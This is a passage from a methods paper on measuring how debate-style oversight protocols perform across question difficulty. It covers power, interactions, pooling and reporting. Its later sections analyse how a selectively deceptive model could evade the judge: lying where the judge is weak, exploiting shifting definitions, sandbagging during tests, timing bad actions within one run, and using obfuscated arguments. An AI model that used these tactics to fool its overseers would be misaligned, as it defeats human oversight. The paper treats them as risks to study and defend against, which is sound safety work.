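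The question terms let questions of the same measured difficulty differ in how easy they are without the protocol and in how much the protocol helps on them. If an analyst includes a term for only the first of these, the model assumes that the protocol has the same effect on every question of equal measured difficulty. When that is false and judges see each question several times, the model overstates the precision of the β₄ estimate. The judge terms let judges differ in their accuracy, in how much difficulty affects them, in how much the protocol helps them, and in how that help changes with difficulty. Experiments with several questions per story also need story terms.

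Analysts call these terms random effects. The model assumes they are draws from a larger population and estimates how much that population varies, rather than estimating an unrelated number for every question and judge. This works better for questions, of which experiments usually have hundreds, than for judges. Kenton and colleagues had four model judges, so any estimate of β₅ from their data would rest on four points, no matter how many questions each judge answered. With so few judges, it is better to estimate a separate protocol effect for each one and limit the conclusion to those judges. A straight line can't show whether debate works best at a moderate gap. Testing that would require a term for the squared gap and more judges to estimate it.

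The coefficients are hard to interpret on their own, so papers should convert them into predicted accuracies at a few levels of difficulty and capability gap. These predictions should average over the random effects, because predictions for a typical question and a typical judge usually exaggerate how far accuracy is from 50%.

### The answer can depend on the scale

Suppose debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on hard questions and from 90% to 93.3% on easy ones.

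| Measure | Hard questions | Easy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in percentage points | 10 | 3.3 |
| Share of errors removed | 25% | 33% |
| Odds ratio | 1.56 | 1.56 |

(The odds ratio is the odds of a correct verdict after debate divided by the odds without it.)

Debate helps more on hard questions than on easy ones if the effect is measured in percentage points, less if it is measured as the share of errors removed, and equally if it is measured as an odds ratio. All three results are correct. Because the odds ratios are equal, β₄ in the regression would be zero, and a paper might report that the effect of debate doesn't depend on difficulty, even though debate corrects three times as many verdicts per 100 hard questions as per 100 easy ones.

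Percentage points suit a developer deciding whether to use a protocol, because they measure the change in the share of verdicts that are correct. The share of errors removed shows whether the remaining mistakes will be more concentrated in hard questions than before. Odds ratios are more useful for studying how a protocol works, because they account for how little room a judge at 90% accuracy has to improve. But they assume a particular curve relating ability to accuracy, and a different curve would give a different β₄. A paper can fit the model in log-odds and still report effects in percentage points, as long as it states which scale its claim uses.

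Loftus analyzed this problem for memory experiments in 1978. Some interactions disappear when researchers stretch one part of the accuracy scale and compress another, while others survive any rescaling that keeps the accuracies in the same order. An interaction survives if the protocol helps on easy questions and hurts on hard ones, because such rescaling can't turn a loss into a gain. It also survives if one group's range contains the other's, as when debate raises accuracy from 60% to 70% on one group of questions and from 62% to 68% on another. Easy and hard questions rarely produce this nested pattern because judges start from different accuracies by design, so most claims that a protocol helps less on hard questions depend on the scale.

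### Allowing for guesses

If the judge either knows the answer or guesses between two options, a rise in accuracy from 60% to 70% on the hard questions means that the share of answers it knows rises from 20% to 40%. On the easy questions, a rise from 90% to 93.3% means that this share rises from 80% to about 87%. The odds of knowing the answer therefore rise by a factor of 2.7 on the hard questions and 1.6 on the easy ones, even though the table's odds ratios for accuracy are equal.

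In the self-play training experiment, debate beat single consultancy by nine points on both easy and hard questions. The ordinary odds ratio is 1.70 on easy questions and 1.46 on hard ones, which suggests that debate helped less on hard questions. Adjusted for guessing, the ratios are about 2.1 and 3.0, which suggests that debate helped more on hard questions. These figures don't account for sampling error, which is large for the adjusted ratio on hard questions because consultancy accuracy there was only 56.7%.

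To include guessing in the regression, analysts can use the curve with a 50% floor from item response theory, replacing a(θ − b) with the right-hand side of the regression equation. Because that curve can't go below 50%, it doesn't suit judges whom a skilled liar can mislead. It is also unstable near the floor, where a rise in accuracy from 51% to 52% doubles the estimated share of answers the judge knows. If accuracy in any stratum falls below 50% by more than chance would explain, the ordinary curve is the safer choice. Otherwise, it makes sense to fit both curves and report whether β₄ keeps its sign. Percentage-point comparisons avoid the issue because adjusting for guessing doubles every gain.

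### Noisy difficulty scores

Errors in the difficulty score, like those in labels from a single run, usually make the protocol's effect look more uniform than it is. In a simple linear analysis, the estimated change in the effect with difficulty is the true change multiplied by the score's *reliability*, the share of its variation that reflects real differences between questions.

Suppose the score is the judge's accuracy over K separate attempts. If the judge's true chance of being right is spread evenly between 0% and 100%, the reliability is K/(K + 2), which is 33% for one attempt and 80% for eight. For two-option questions with true accuracies spread evenly between 50% and 100%, the reliability is K/(K + 8), which is only 50% for eight attempts and 89% for 64. With eight attempts at these two-option questions, a real drop of ten points in the protocol's effect from one level of difficulty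 to another would appear as a drop of about five.

A non-significant interaction is therefore weak evidence of a constant effect unless the paper reports the reliability of its difficulty scores. Analysts can estimate reliability by calculating the scores separately from two halves of the attempts and checking how closely they agree. They can also estimate each question's difficulty and the protocol effect in the same model, so that uncertainty about difficulty carries through to β₄. This corrects the shrinkage on average but gives a wider interval, because noisy scores contain less information.

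Noise in the difficulty score can also create a false effect of the capability gap. If experimenters give weaker judges harder questions, adjusting for a noisy difficulty score removes only part of the difference in difficulty, and the rest shows up as an effect of the gap. Having every judge answer the same questions prevents this.

### Several strata at once

Testing a useless protocol in ten independent strata gives a 40% chance of finding at least one significant effect. The *Holm correction* limits this risk. Analysts sort the p-values from smallest to largest, then compare the smallest with 0.05 divided by the number of tests, the next with 0.05 divided by one fewer, and so on. They stop at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold and treat it and all larger ones as non-significant.

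Elasky and colleagues' five main comparisons of debate with consultancy have p-values of less than 0.001, less than 0.001, 0.003, 0.234 and 0.930. The first three are below their limits of 0.01, 0.0125 and 0.0167, so those gains remain significant. The fourth exceeds its limit of 0.025, so the procedure stops before the fifth.

How many tests to correct for is partly a matter of judgment. The paper contains about 30 comparisons in several groups, and the researchers do not correct across groups. If there were no real effects and the tests were independent, about 1.5 of the 30 would be significant by chance. The strongest results, with p-values below 0.001, would survive a correction for all 30. The Claude Opus result (p = 0.003) might not, because the limit is 0.0017 for the smallest of 30 p-values and rises slowly for the larger ones.

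The best way to avoid a large correction is to run fewer tests. A claim that the effect declines with difficulty needs one test of the trend rather than a separate test in each of ten strata. Holm correction doesn't make the estimates less noisy. If a paper highlights whichever stratum shows the largest effect, that effect is probably an overestimate even if it is significant.

*Partial pooling* moves each stratum's estimate towards the overall average, and moves noisier estimates further. The stratum's own result gets a weight of τ²/(τ² + SE²), where τ is the standard deviation of the true effects between strata. Suppose the average effect is +8 points, τ is 4, and one subject area has an estimated effect of −6 with a standard error of 7. Its weight is 16/65, or about 25%, and the pooled estimate is about +4.6. With a standard error of 3, the weight would be 64% and the pooled estimate about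 −1.

Pooling works well for subject areas, when experimenters have no reason to expect one to differ from the others. It works less well for a hard subset, where they already suspect the protocol might fail. It could pull a noisy loss on hard questions towards a gain on easy ones and so hide the result the experiment was designed to detect. Pooling towards a trend line across difficulty levels helps a little, but a sudden drop at the hardest level would still look smaller than it was. Papers that pool should print the raw estimate for the hard subset beside the pooled one.

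### Deciding on the strata before seeing the results

Corrections for multiple tests work only if readers know how many analyses the researchers tried. Researchers who can choose between four difficulty measures, three cutoffs and two scales have 24 ways to compare easy and hard questions, and can find a significant difference by chance without consciously looking for one. To prevent this, they can publish a dated plan before running the protocol. The plan should name the difficulty measure, the cutoffs, the comparison condition, the scale, the statistical model, the rules for excluding questions and any non-inferiority margin. Researchers can still change a plan that turns out to be bad, but readers will see what changed.

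Planned strata can't cover everything, because nobody knows in advance how a protocol will fail. In an exploratory analysis, Recchia and colleagues found evidence that arguments for both answers help people when the model is wrong. This may be the most useful result in the experiment, and a rule against unplanned breakdowns would have discouraged the analysis that produced it.

Exploratory breakdowns need clear labels, though. Carro and colleagues divided their human judges by confidence before the debate, using three different cutoffs. The less confident judges gained 3.8 to 4.6 points more than the others, but the difference wasn't significant at any cutoff when tested directly (all p > 0.15). The researchers report this in their results section, but in their introduction they list the greater benefit to less confident judges as a finding without this caveat. The similar results at all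 three cutoffs add little support, because most judges fall into the same group each time.

Researchers label a breakdown well when they say that they chose it after seeing the data and report how many others they tried. They also give an estimate and an interval, and they don't present the p-value as confirmation. With enough questions, they can explore one half and save the other for a single test of whatever they find.

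Elasky and colleagues' hypothesis that debate helps when the critic is better than the judge at labelling answers should be tested on new pairings. Debate helped in three of their five pairings, and the critic's lead was largest in those three. An unrelated measure would rank those three highest one time in ten, since there are ten ways to choose three pairings from five. Elasky and colleagues also consider at least two other predictors, the judge's own capability and the critic's advantage at checking answers over producing them. With three unrelated and independent measures, the chance that at least one would match is about 27%. The experiment with the stronger Qwen judge makes a coincidence less likely, but it used the same problems and debaters as one of the original pairings. A cleaner test would measure the critic's lead in several new pairings and publish a prediction for each before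 running the debates.

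## Sample size and a worked report

Kenton and colleagues drew 128 questions for each of their nine tasks. The standard error of an accuracy p on n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n), so a judge that scores 60% on 128 questions has a 95% interval of about 8.5 points either side. If a third of the questions are hard, the same score on those roughly 43 questions has an interval of about 15 points either side. A true accuracy of 45% or 75% would fit the data, so readers couldn't tell a judge that guesses from one that does fairly well. Kenton and colleagues made about 5 million model calls, but these covered many protocols, judges and settings on the same 1,152 questions.

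Comparing two conditions takes more questions. *Power* is the chance that an experiment finds a significant effect when the effect is real, and researchers usually aim for 80%. If each condition has its own questions, the number needed per condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise from 60% to 70% takes 7.85 × 0.45/0.01, or about 350 questions per condition. With 43 per condition, the power is about 16%.

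Detecting small differences takes far more questions. Chandrahas (2026) used *evalci*, a free software library for this kind of calculation, to reanalyze the MMLU scores of nine language models on 14,042 questions. Three of the eight gaps between neighbors in the ranking weren't significant after a Holm correction; those three were 0.8 to 1.3 points. Only the overall scores were public, so the analysis had to treat the models as if they had answered different questions. A paired test might have separated some of them.

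Experiments with human judges are usually much smaller. In one of Carro and colleagues' groups, people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related claim. Their accuracy rose from 50.6% before the debate to 58.4% after it, with a p-value of 1.0. These percentages are consistent with a group of 89 people. If 40% of people switched from right to wrong or from wrong to right, a group would need about 500 people for an 80% chance of detecting a gain that size, nearly as many as the 507 in all five groups combined.

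### Why an interaction needs four or sixteen times the sample

*You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023), a post on a statistics blog, derives a rule for planning sample sizes. Suppose an experiment has N verdicts, half on easy questions and half on hard ones, and half of the verdicts in each group come after a debate. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single verdict, scored 1 if right and 0 if wrong, and assume σ is the same in all four conditions.

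The average effect of debate is the difference between two averages of N/2 verdicts each. Its standard error is

√(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N

The interaction (the effect on hard questions minus the effect on easy ones) combines four averages of N/4 verdicts each, so its standard error is

√(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The interaction therefore has twice the standard error of the average effect. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so detecting an interaction as large as the average effect takes four times as many verdicts, and detecting one half as large takes sixteen times as many. The ratio is the same when every question appears in both conditions, because the interaction still compares two halves of the data.

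The next table applies the rule to a protocol with an average effect of ten points.

| Effect on easy questions | Effect on hard questions | Interaction | Sample needed, relative to the average effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| +12.5 | +7.5 | −5 | 16 times |
| +15 | +5 | −10 | 4 times |
| +20 | 0 | −20 | The same |
| +25 | −5 | −30 | Less than half |

*How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?*, a guide for psychologists, classifies interactions by shape for this reason. It calls an effect partially attenuated if it shrinks in one group, fully attenuated if it vanishes, and reversed if it changes sign. A protocol whose benefit disappears on hard questions is therefore much easier to detect than one whose benefit only shrinks. In medicine, *Design, analysis and presentation of factorial randomised controlled trials* reports that a trial needs 664 patients to detect an interaction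 of 0.6 standard deviations and 10,624 to detect one of 0.15.

The third row seems to show that a small sample can detect a complete failure on hard questions, but the sample size there is relative to the one needed to detect the ten-point average. Researchers often start from an earlier experiment that used only easy questions and found the full 20 points. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, calculates how large a follow-up must be in this case. If the effect vanishes in the new group, the follow-up needs twice as many subjects per cell and twice as many cells, or four times the original total. If the effect falls by 70%, an original study of 100 people needs a follow-up of 800.

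An experiment with 80% power for the average effect has only about 10% power for an interaction half as large. If the interaction is significant in such an experiment, its estimate is on average more than three times the true size. The rule also assumes equal numbers of easy and hard questions. If a share h of the questions is hard, the interaction's standard error is 1/√(h(1 − h)) times that of the average effect. With 20% hard questions, this ratio is 2.5, and the sample-size multipliers rise from 4 and 16 to about 6 and 25.

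### Using the same questions in every condition

With the same questions in both conditions, the sample size depends on how often the judge's result changes. If it changes on a share c of the questions and the effect is δ, the number of questions needed is

n = 7.85 × (c − δ²)/δ²

For a ten-point effect, the formula gives about 150 questions if the result changes on 20% of them and about 230 if it changes on 30%. If a judge's results in the two conditions were unrelated, they would differ on 46% of the questions for a rise from 60% to 70%. The formula would then give about 350 again, which is still half as many different questions as two separate samples would need.

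Pairing costs nothing extra with a model judge. With human judges, differences between the people who see each question add noise.

### A study of 1,000 questions

This experiment completes the earlier three-stratum example. One model judge answers 1,000 questions alone and again with the protocol. The experimenters sorted the questions into the three strata using separate unaided attempts, and no two questions share a story. "Gained" counts questions the judge got right only with the protocol, and "lost" counts those it got right only alone.

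| Stratum | Questions | Expert alone | Judge alone | Judge with protocol | Gained / lost | Effect in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 500 | 98% | 85% | 97% | 65 / 5 | +12 (8.9 to 15.1) |
| Medium | 300 | 94% | 70% | 80% | 45 / 15 | +10 (5.1 to 14.9) |
| Hard | 200 | 85% | 55% | 50% | 30 / 40 | −5 (−13.2 to 3.2) |
| All | 1,000 | 94.2% | 74.5% | 82.5% | 140 / 60 | +8 (5.3 to 10.7) |
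| Hard minus easy | | | | | | −17 (−25.7 to −8.3) |
| Hard share of errors | | | 35% | 57% | | +22 (16 to 28) |

The intervals for the effects use the paired standard error from the previous section, which is 4.2 points for the hard questions, 1.6 for the easy ones and about 4.5 for the difference between the two effects.

The whole interval for the difference is below zero, so the experiment shows that the protocol has a smaller effect on hard questions than on easy ones. This conclusion doesn't depend on the scale used to measure the effect. With the protocol, the judge makes 80% fewer errors on easy questions and about 11% more on hard ones. The odds ratios are 5.7 for easy questions and 0.8 for hard ones.

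The experiment doesn't establish that the protocol harms the judge on hard questions. If the protocol had no effect there, a difference of at least five points in either direction would still appear about 23% of the time. The experiment also doesn't establish that the protocol is harmless, because the interval includes a loss of 13 points. An accurate abstract would report the eight-point average gain, the 17-point difference between easy and hard questions, and the uncertainty about whether the protocol helps or hurts on the hard ones.

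A loss of five points would matter to a developer, but this experiment had only about a 22% chance of detecting one. The minimum detectable effect on hard questions, 2.8 times the standard error, is nearly 12 points. An 80% chance of detecting a five-point loss would require about 1,100 hard questions if the judge's results changed as often as they did here. With 128 questions in the same proportions, the interval on hard questions would run from about −28 to +18, and the experiment would probably miss even the 17-point difference.

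### Oversampling hard questions

The experimenters could get a better estimate on hard questions without a larger experiment by including more of them and fewer easy ones. This changes the mix, so the overall effect has to give each stratum its share in the original set and not its share in the sample:

overall effect = Σ wₛdₛ, with standard error √(Σ wₛ²SEₛ²)

Here dₛ is the effect in stratum s, SEₛ is its standard error, and wₛ is the stratum's share of the set that the overall figure is meant to describe. The next table compares the original design with one that has 500 hard questions, assuming the same rates of gains and losses.

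| Half-width of 95% interval (points) | 500 easy, 300 medium, 200 hard | 300 easy, 200 medium, 500 hard |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Medium | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Hard | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Hard minus easy | 8.7 | 6.5 |
| All, reweighted | 2.7 | 2.9 |

The interval on hard questions shrinks by more than a third, while the overall interval hardly widens. Mild oversampling of hard questions makes the overall estimate slightly more precise, because the judge's results change more often on those questions, so they need more data. The narrowest overall interval comes from about 420 easy, 310 medium and 280 hard questions.

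Forgetting to reweight would be a serious mistake, because the plain average over the oversampled questions is +3 points, compared with +8 for the original mix. Papers should print the weights and explain where they come from, so that readers interested in a different mix can substitute their own.

The main burden is finding enough hard questions. If 20% of a pool is hard, the experimenters have to sort 2,500 questions to find 500 hard ones. At 64 unaided attempts per question, they need 160,000 answers before the first debate. Reviewers also have to check more hard questions for wrong answer keys.

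### Keeping difficulty continuous

Replacing strata with a continuous difficulty score requires no new data. If the scores are spread evenly and the protocol's effect changes linearly with difficulty, sorting the questions into k equal bins keeps 1 − 1/k² of the information about the slope. That is 75% with two bins, 89% with three and 99% with ten. Switching from two bins to the continuous score therefore adds as much information about the slope as having about a third more questions.

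This advantage depends on the straight line being roughly right. In the worked study, the effects are +12, +10 and −5. A line fitted to the three strata at equal spacing would predict about +13, +6 and −2, which understates the gain on medium questions and the drop on hard ones. A curve would fit better, but it requires estimating more quantities and so loses some of the precision.

### More questions or more repeats

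Asking the judge the same questions again is often easier than finding new ones, but it may not help much. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 language models on 99 programming problems, five times with each of two prompts. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems. Even unlimited repeats would have narrowed the interval around a model's score by only 14% for the median model and 23% at most, because the rest of the uncertainty came from the choice of problems.

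Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that repeats help much more when researchers compare two models on the same questions. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, so subtracting one score from the other cancels much of the variation between questions. Most of the remaining variation is chance variation in the answers, which repeats can average away. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two typical models with about 50% accuracy must differ by 11 points for a significant result in an unpaired comparison and by 8 in a paired one. Averaging over repeats lowers the paired threshold to between 2 and 4 points.

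The findings are compatible because Zhou and colleagues' concerns a single score and Wang's concerns a difference between scores. Sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, also matters. Zhou and colleagues used 0.3, while Wang found that answer noise was the larger part of the total noise at temperatures of 0.7 to 1. A protocol effect is a difference, so Wang's result is more relevant here. But a debate may help a lot on some questions and mislead the judge on others, and repeated runs on the same questions can't average away that variation.

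Miller gives a formula that covers both cases:

n = 7.85 × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B)/δ²

Here ω² is how much the true effect varies between questions, σ_A² and σ_B² are the answer noise in the two conditions, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of attempts per question. In Miller's example, ω² is 1/9 and both noise terms are 1/6. With 198 questions, going from one attempt per question to ten lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 points to 7.5, and unlimited attempts would lower it only to 6.6. About 610 questions with one attempt each would also reach 7.5, with less than a third as many answers as 198 questions with ten attempts each.

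If more questions are available for free, it is better to add them. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to allocate a fixed number of model calls on MMLU. Asking every question three times produced 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as adding questions first and then varying the prompt once the questions ran out.

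But good hard questions are rarely free. According to Zhou and colleagues, the best number of repeats is the square root of (answer noise ÷ question noise) × (cost of a verified question ÷ cost of one run). If a question costs 100 times as much as a run, their benchmark's noise ratio of 0.28 gives about five repeats. Miller's figures for a paired difference have a ratio of 3, which gives about 17. With Miller's ratio and the same total cost, the standard error would be about 10% above the lowest possible with five repeats and about 70% above it with a single run. A few repeats are therefore worthwhile once the supply of hard questions runs out. They should include new debates as well as new verdicts, because judging the same transcript again doesn't average out chance differences in how the debate went.

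If the judge answers immediately, without writing out its reasoning, experimenters can avoid answer noise by recording the probability it gives to the correct option. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce this noise. In one of his examples, lowering it triples the variation between questions, which repeats can't reduce.

Human judges may justify more repeats because they differ from one another. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) reports that collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to reach statistical significance. It uses safety and toxicity ratings, on which people often disagree, so the advantage may be smaller for questions with a definite answer.

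### What a report should contain

A report with the following contents would let readers check a claim about hard questions:

- The difficulty measure and its source, including which people or models it describes, when they were tested, the number of attempts and the cutoffs.
- The number of questions in each stratum, before and after exclusions. Elasky and colleagues excluded fewer than 5% of questions and compared protocols only on those with valid results in every format.
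- Accuracy in every stratum under every comparison condition, including the judge alone, the expert alone and any rival protocol such as consultancy.
- The effect in each stratum with its interval and the counts of questions gained and lost. A null result also needs the minimum detectable effect.
- The interaction with its interval, and the scale on which it was measured.
- The hard share of errors, next to the error rate on hard questions.
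- The label audit, with the number of questions checked and found faulty in each stratum, and the results without the faulty ones.
- The data for each question.

Suppose reviewers auditing the worked study find 12 wrong answer keys among its 200 hard questions, and that the judge "lost" six of those 12 questions and "gained" one. Excluding the 12 shrinks the estimated effect on hard questions from −5 to about −2.7 points.

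Chandrahas uses a simple data table with a row for each answer and columns for the question, the model, the score, the subset and the attempt number. A table for an oversight experiment also needs columns for the protocol, the judge, the expert model, the answer that each debater or consultant defended, and a label for any story that several questions share. Elasky and colleagues released their prompts and stored outputs, along with checksums that let others confirm they have the same files. With data like these, someone who doubts the difficulty measure can sort the questions by another measure and recalculate every row of the results table without running a new debate.

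## What accuracy on hard questions says about models that deceive selectively

A judge's average accuracy only predicts how many of a model's lies the judge will catch if the model lies on randomly chosen questions. A model that deceives selectively would presumably lie on questions where the judge is unreliable, so the judge's accuracy on those questions would matter more than its average accuracy.

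In the three-stratum example, the judge with the protocol is right on 82.5% of all questions and 50% of the hard ones. If the model lies on questions picked at random, 17.5% of its lies succeed, compared with 50% if it lies only on hard questions. In general, the share of lies that succeed is Σ gₛ(1 − pₛ), where gₛ is the share of the lies that fall in stratum s and pₛ is the judge's accuracy there.

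In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) treat selective deception as the main way their argument could fail. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, and theirs covers an AI trained through debate that does research inside an AI company. They worry that the AI would save its harmful outputs for cases in which the people judging the debates can't catch them.

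The same pattern could arise without the model planning it. If training penalizes the lies a judge catches and rewards the ones it misses, the remaining lies will be concentrated on questions where the judge fails to detect them.

### Can the model tell which questions the judge finds hard?

A model that deceives selectively needs at least a rough estimate of where the judge is weak. Models' difficulty ratings correlate only weakly with students' results, which suggests that current models would be bad at choosing when to deceive. Li and colleagues also asked models to rate questions while imagining weak, average or strong students. No single role helped consistently, but averaging the ratings across roles raised the correlation between GPT-5's ratings and real difficulty from 0.34 to 0.47.

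A model may also hold information that it doesn't state when asked. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 language models. These probes are simple formulas that predict a quantity from a model's internal activations. On problems from the American Mathematics Competitions, the best probe's predictions correlated at 0.88 with difficulty for people, and predictions tended to be better for larger models. The researchers supplied the probes' difficulty labels, so this shows that the information is present, not that a model would use it to decide when to lie. But a model trained against a judge also receives labels, because each reward indicates whether an argument worked.

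Suppose the model lies on the 20% of questions it expects the judge to find hardest, and that its expectations and the true difficulties are roughly normally distributed.

| Correlation between expected and true difficulty | Share of lies that succeed |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 17.5% |
| 0.28 | about 24% |
| 0.88 | about 42% |
| 1 | 50% |

A model with a correlation of 0.28 gains little from choosing which questions to lie on, although it could raise its success rate to about 30% by lying only on the 1% it expects to be hardest. A model that could use the information the best probe extracted would get most of the way to the worst case in the table.

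### Hard questions are not always the exploitable ones

The table assumes that the experimenters' strata match the judge's weaknesses. The two may differ, especially if the difficulty scores come from people and the judge is a model. Sugiura, Yamada and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?*, compared people and language models on Japanese quiz questions. The models had more trouble than people with answers that have no Wikipedia entry, and also struggled with numerical answers.

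The judge could have weaknesses even on easy questions. With the protocol, the judge in the worked study gets 15 of the 500 easy questions wrong. These errors could be unrelated, or they could all come from one trick that the judge always falls for. Buhl and colleagues suggest one such trick, defining the same term differently in different parts of an argument when the judge sees only one part. A model that knew the trick could use it to deceive the judge every time on easy questions, even though the judge's measured accuracy on them is 97%.

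The 50% accuracy on hard questions is ambiguous in the same way. If the judge guesses at random on each one, a developer could hold five independent debates and accept an answer only if it wins all five, and about 3% of lies would get through. If the judge is always fooled on half of the hard questions and never on the rest, repeating the debate changes nothing, and a model that can tell the two halves apart could lie only where the judge is always fooled and never be caught. Repeated debates on the same questions would show which case applies.

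Accuracy also misses deception that leaves the verdict correct. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a protocol can produce the right verdict from accurate statements without controlling what else the transcript conveys. A debater could defend the right answer by selecting true facts that also leave the judge with a false impression of something else.

### Assigned lies and chosen lies

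Debates with assigned sides include a lie on every question, so experimenters don't have to wait for a model to lie or guess which questions it would lie about. They can measure how often lies fail in each stratum, and readers can use the formula above with whatever distribution of lies worries them. This partly answers the objection that benchmark accuracy doesn't account for deliberate deception.

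But the debater lies because it is instructed to. Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, acknowledge that their results, like those of earlier debate experiments, depend on current models' ability to imitate misaligned behavior reasonably well. A model that chose its own lies could pick the ones it argues best. Kenton and colleagues' judges did worse when the consultant argued for a wrong answer it had chosen itself, although this may be because those questions were harder.

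A deceptive model that recognized the experiment as a test could also deliberately defend wrong answers badly, making the judge look more reliable than it is. Buhl and colleagues discuss a related problem in training called *exploration hacking*, in which a model avoids trying strategies that training would reinforce, such as presenting counterarguments it is hiding from people. Their safety case needs evidence that this isn't happening, and they say nobody yet knows how to get it.

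Elasky and colleagues let their critic give its own verdict instead of assigning it a lie to defend. That is a more natural way to study honest mistakes, but it tests the judge only on errors the expert model made by accident, not on errors it chose because the judge would miss them.

### Difficulty and stakes

A hard question can be unimportant, and an easy one can matter a great deal. Checking whether a clever change makes an internal program slightly faster may take an expert, while almost any programmer can see that a one-line change makes a private file public. To take this into account, experimenters can give each question a cost cᵢ for a wrong verdict and calculate

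cost-weighted error rate = Σ cᵢeᵢ / Σ cᵢ

where eᵢ is the judge's chance of getting question i wrong. In this invented example, weighting by cost reverses the ranking of two protocols.

| Questions | Share | Cost of a mistake | Errors, protocol A | Errors, protocol B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, low stakes | 60% | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| Easy, high stakes | 10% | 100 | 2% | 10% |
| Hard, low stakes | 30% | 1 | 45% | 25% |
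| All, unweighted | | | 16.7% | 11.5% |
| All, weighted by cost | | | 3.3% | 10.1% |

Protocol B has the better average and is much better on hard questions, but its cost-weighted error rate is three times as high. The example also shows that a deceptive model would not necessarily pick questions on which the judge is unreliable. A model that ignored the risk of getting caught would pick the questions with the largest cᵢeᵢ. Under protocol A, cᵢeᵢ is 2 for the easy high-stakes questions and 0.45 for the hard ones, so the model would pick the easy high-stakes questions, even though the judge is 98% accurate on them. A more cautious model might deceive only on the hard questions.

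Buhl and colleagues suggest that humans may make serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so that the remaining errors do little harm. That seems plausible, but questions about science-fiction stories can't test it, because a wrong verdict on them does no harm.

An average is the right figure in low-stakes situations, which Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, defines as those where no small number of decisions matters much. Only average behavior over a long period then counts, and developers have time to retrain a model that goes wrong. Suppose ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the number of decisions made before retraining takes effect. The aim is to keep the total loss over T decisions, relative to an aligned model, within a constant multiple of ρk√T. Because √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision would shrink over time.

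That result holds only if the training signal is always right. Buhl and colleagues add a second term, ρε′T, for a signal that leaves the model wrong on a share ε′ of decisions. This term's loss per decision never shrinks, because retraining on the judge's mistakes doesn't correct them.

Buhl and colleagues' setting is meant to be low-stakes because sabotaging a research project would take several bad actions. Suppose one run of the system has 1,000 actions, sabotage takes ten bad ones, and the average error rate is 0.1%. If errors are independent, about one run in nine million has ten or more. But a model could behave perfectly in nine runs, take all ten bad actions in the tenth, and have the same average error rate. Buhl and colleagues reset the system between runs so that the runs can't coordinate, but a model could still misbehave in one run in ten at random. The error rate therefore has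 to hold within each run.

### Beyond the questions with known answers

Experiments need questions with known answers, so researchers have to extrapolate to harder questions, and the same data can support very different extrapolations. In the worked study, the protocol effects were +12, +10 and −5 points. A straight line fitted to these three figures, weighted equally, predicts about −11 for a fourth, still harder stratum, while a quadratic curve through all three predicts −33. If the judge and the expert model would both be guessing in that stratum, the effect should be close to zero.

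One check is to hold out the hardest questions and predict the effect on them from the results on easier ones. A line through the effects on easy and medium questions predicts +8 on hard questions, but the measured effect was −5, with an interval whose upper end is 3.2. Extrapolating from the easier questions would therefore have overestimated the effect. A successful prediction would be some evidence that the trend continues, though only for similar questions.

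Questions without known answers may differ from those with known answers in kind as well as difficulty. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested whether debate stops a model from learning to please an AI judge without solving the problem. It warns that results may differ for value judgments, tasks with no clear right answer and outputs that people struggle to evaluate. The judge and the trained model were also built and trained in similar ways, which may not resemble a person overseeing a superhuman system. That similarity would be fairly realistic, though, if developers use each generation of models to judge the next.

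### Obfuscated arguments

The trend could also fail to hold because of how a liar argues. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano found that in human debates about physics problems, dishonest debaters could often build a long argument in which both sides knew there was a mistake but neither could find it. They called this the problem of *obfuscated arguments*.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large number that is the product of two secret primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, so the question is easy. The dishonest debater claims that it is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges, and says that each range contains no factor. One of those claims must be false, but to show which, the honest debater would have to find a factor, and no known method can do that in a reasonable time. If the argument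 has 64 equally plausible steps and the honest debater can challenge only one, it finds the flaw less than 2% of the time.

A difficulty measure based on solve rates would classify this question as easy. Most experiments also can't reveal the problem, because their debates are short and don't break arguments into many layers. Steady accuracy from easy to hard questions in a three-round debate is therefore little evidence about longer debates.

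Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose a protocol in which one model, the prover, breaks its answer into subclaims and another, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and labels its probability too high or too low. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither model can identify it. The estimator can assign each a 90% probability. The subclaim the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only ten points and the prover gains little.

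In prover-estimator debate, an honest estimator can provably win on average across all questions, with computing power comparable to the prover's. If training also reaches the intended equilibrium, and the model can nearly always support its answers with suitable arguments, it answers more than 1 − 5ε of questions correctly, for a parameter ε. With ε at 1%, the model could be wrong on almost 5% of questions, and the guarantee doesn't limit which ones. If a fifth of the questions are hard and all the errors fall on those, the model would be wrong on almost a quarter of them. Halving ε quadruples the bound on the estimator's size.

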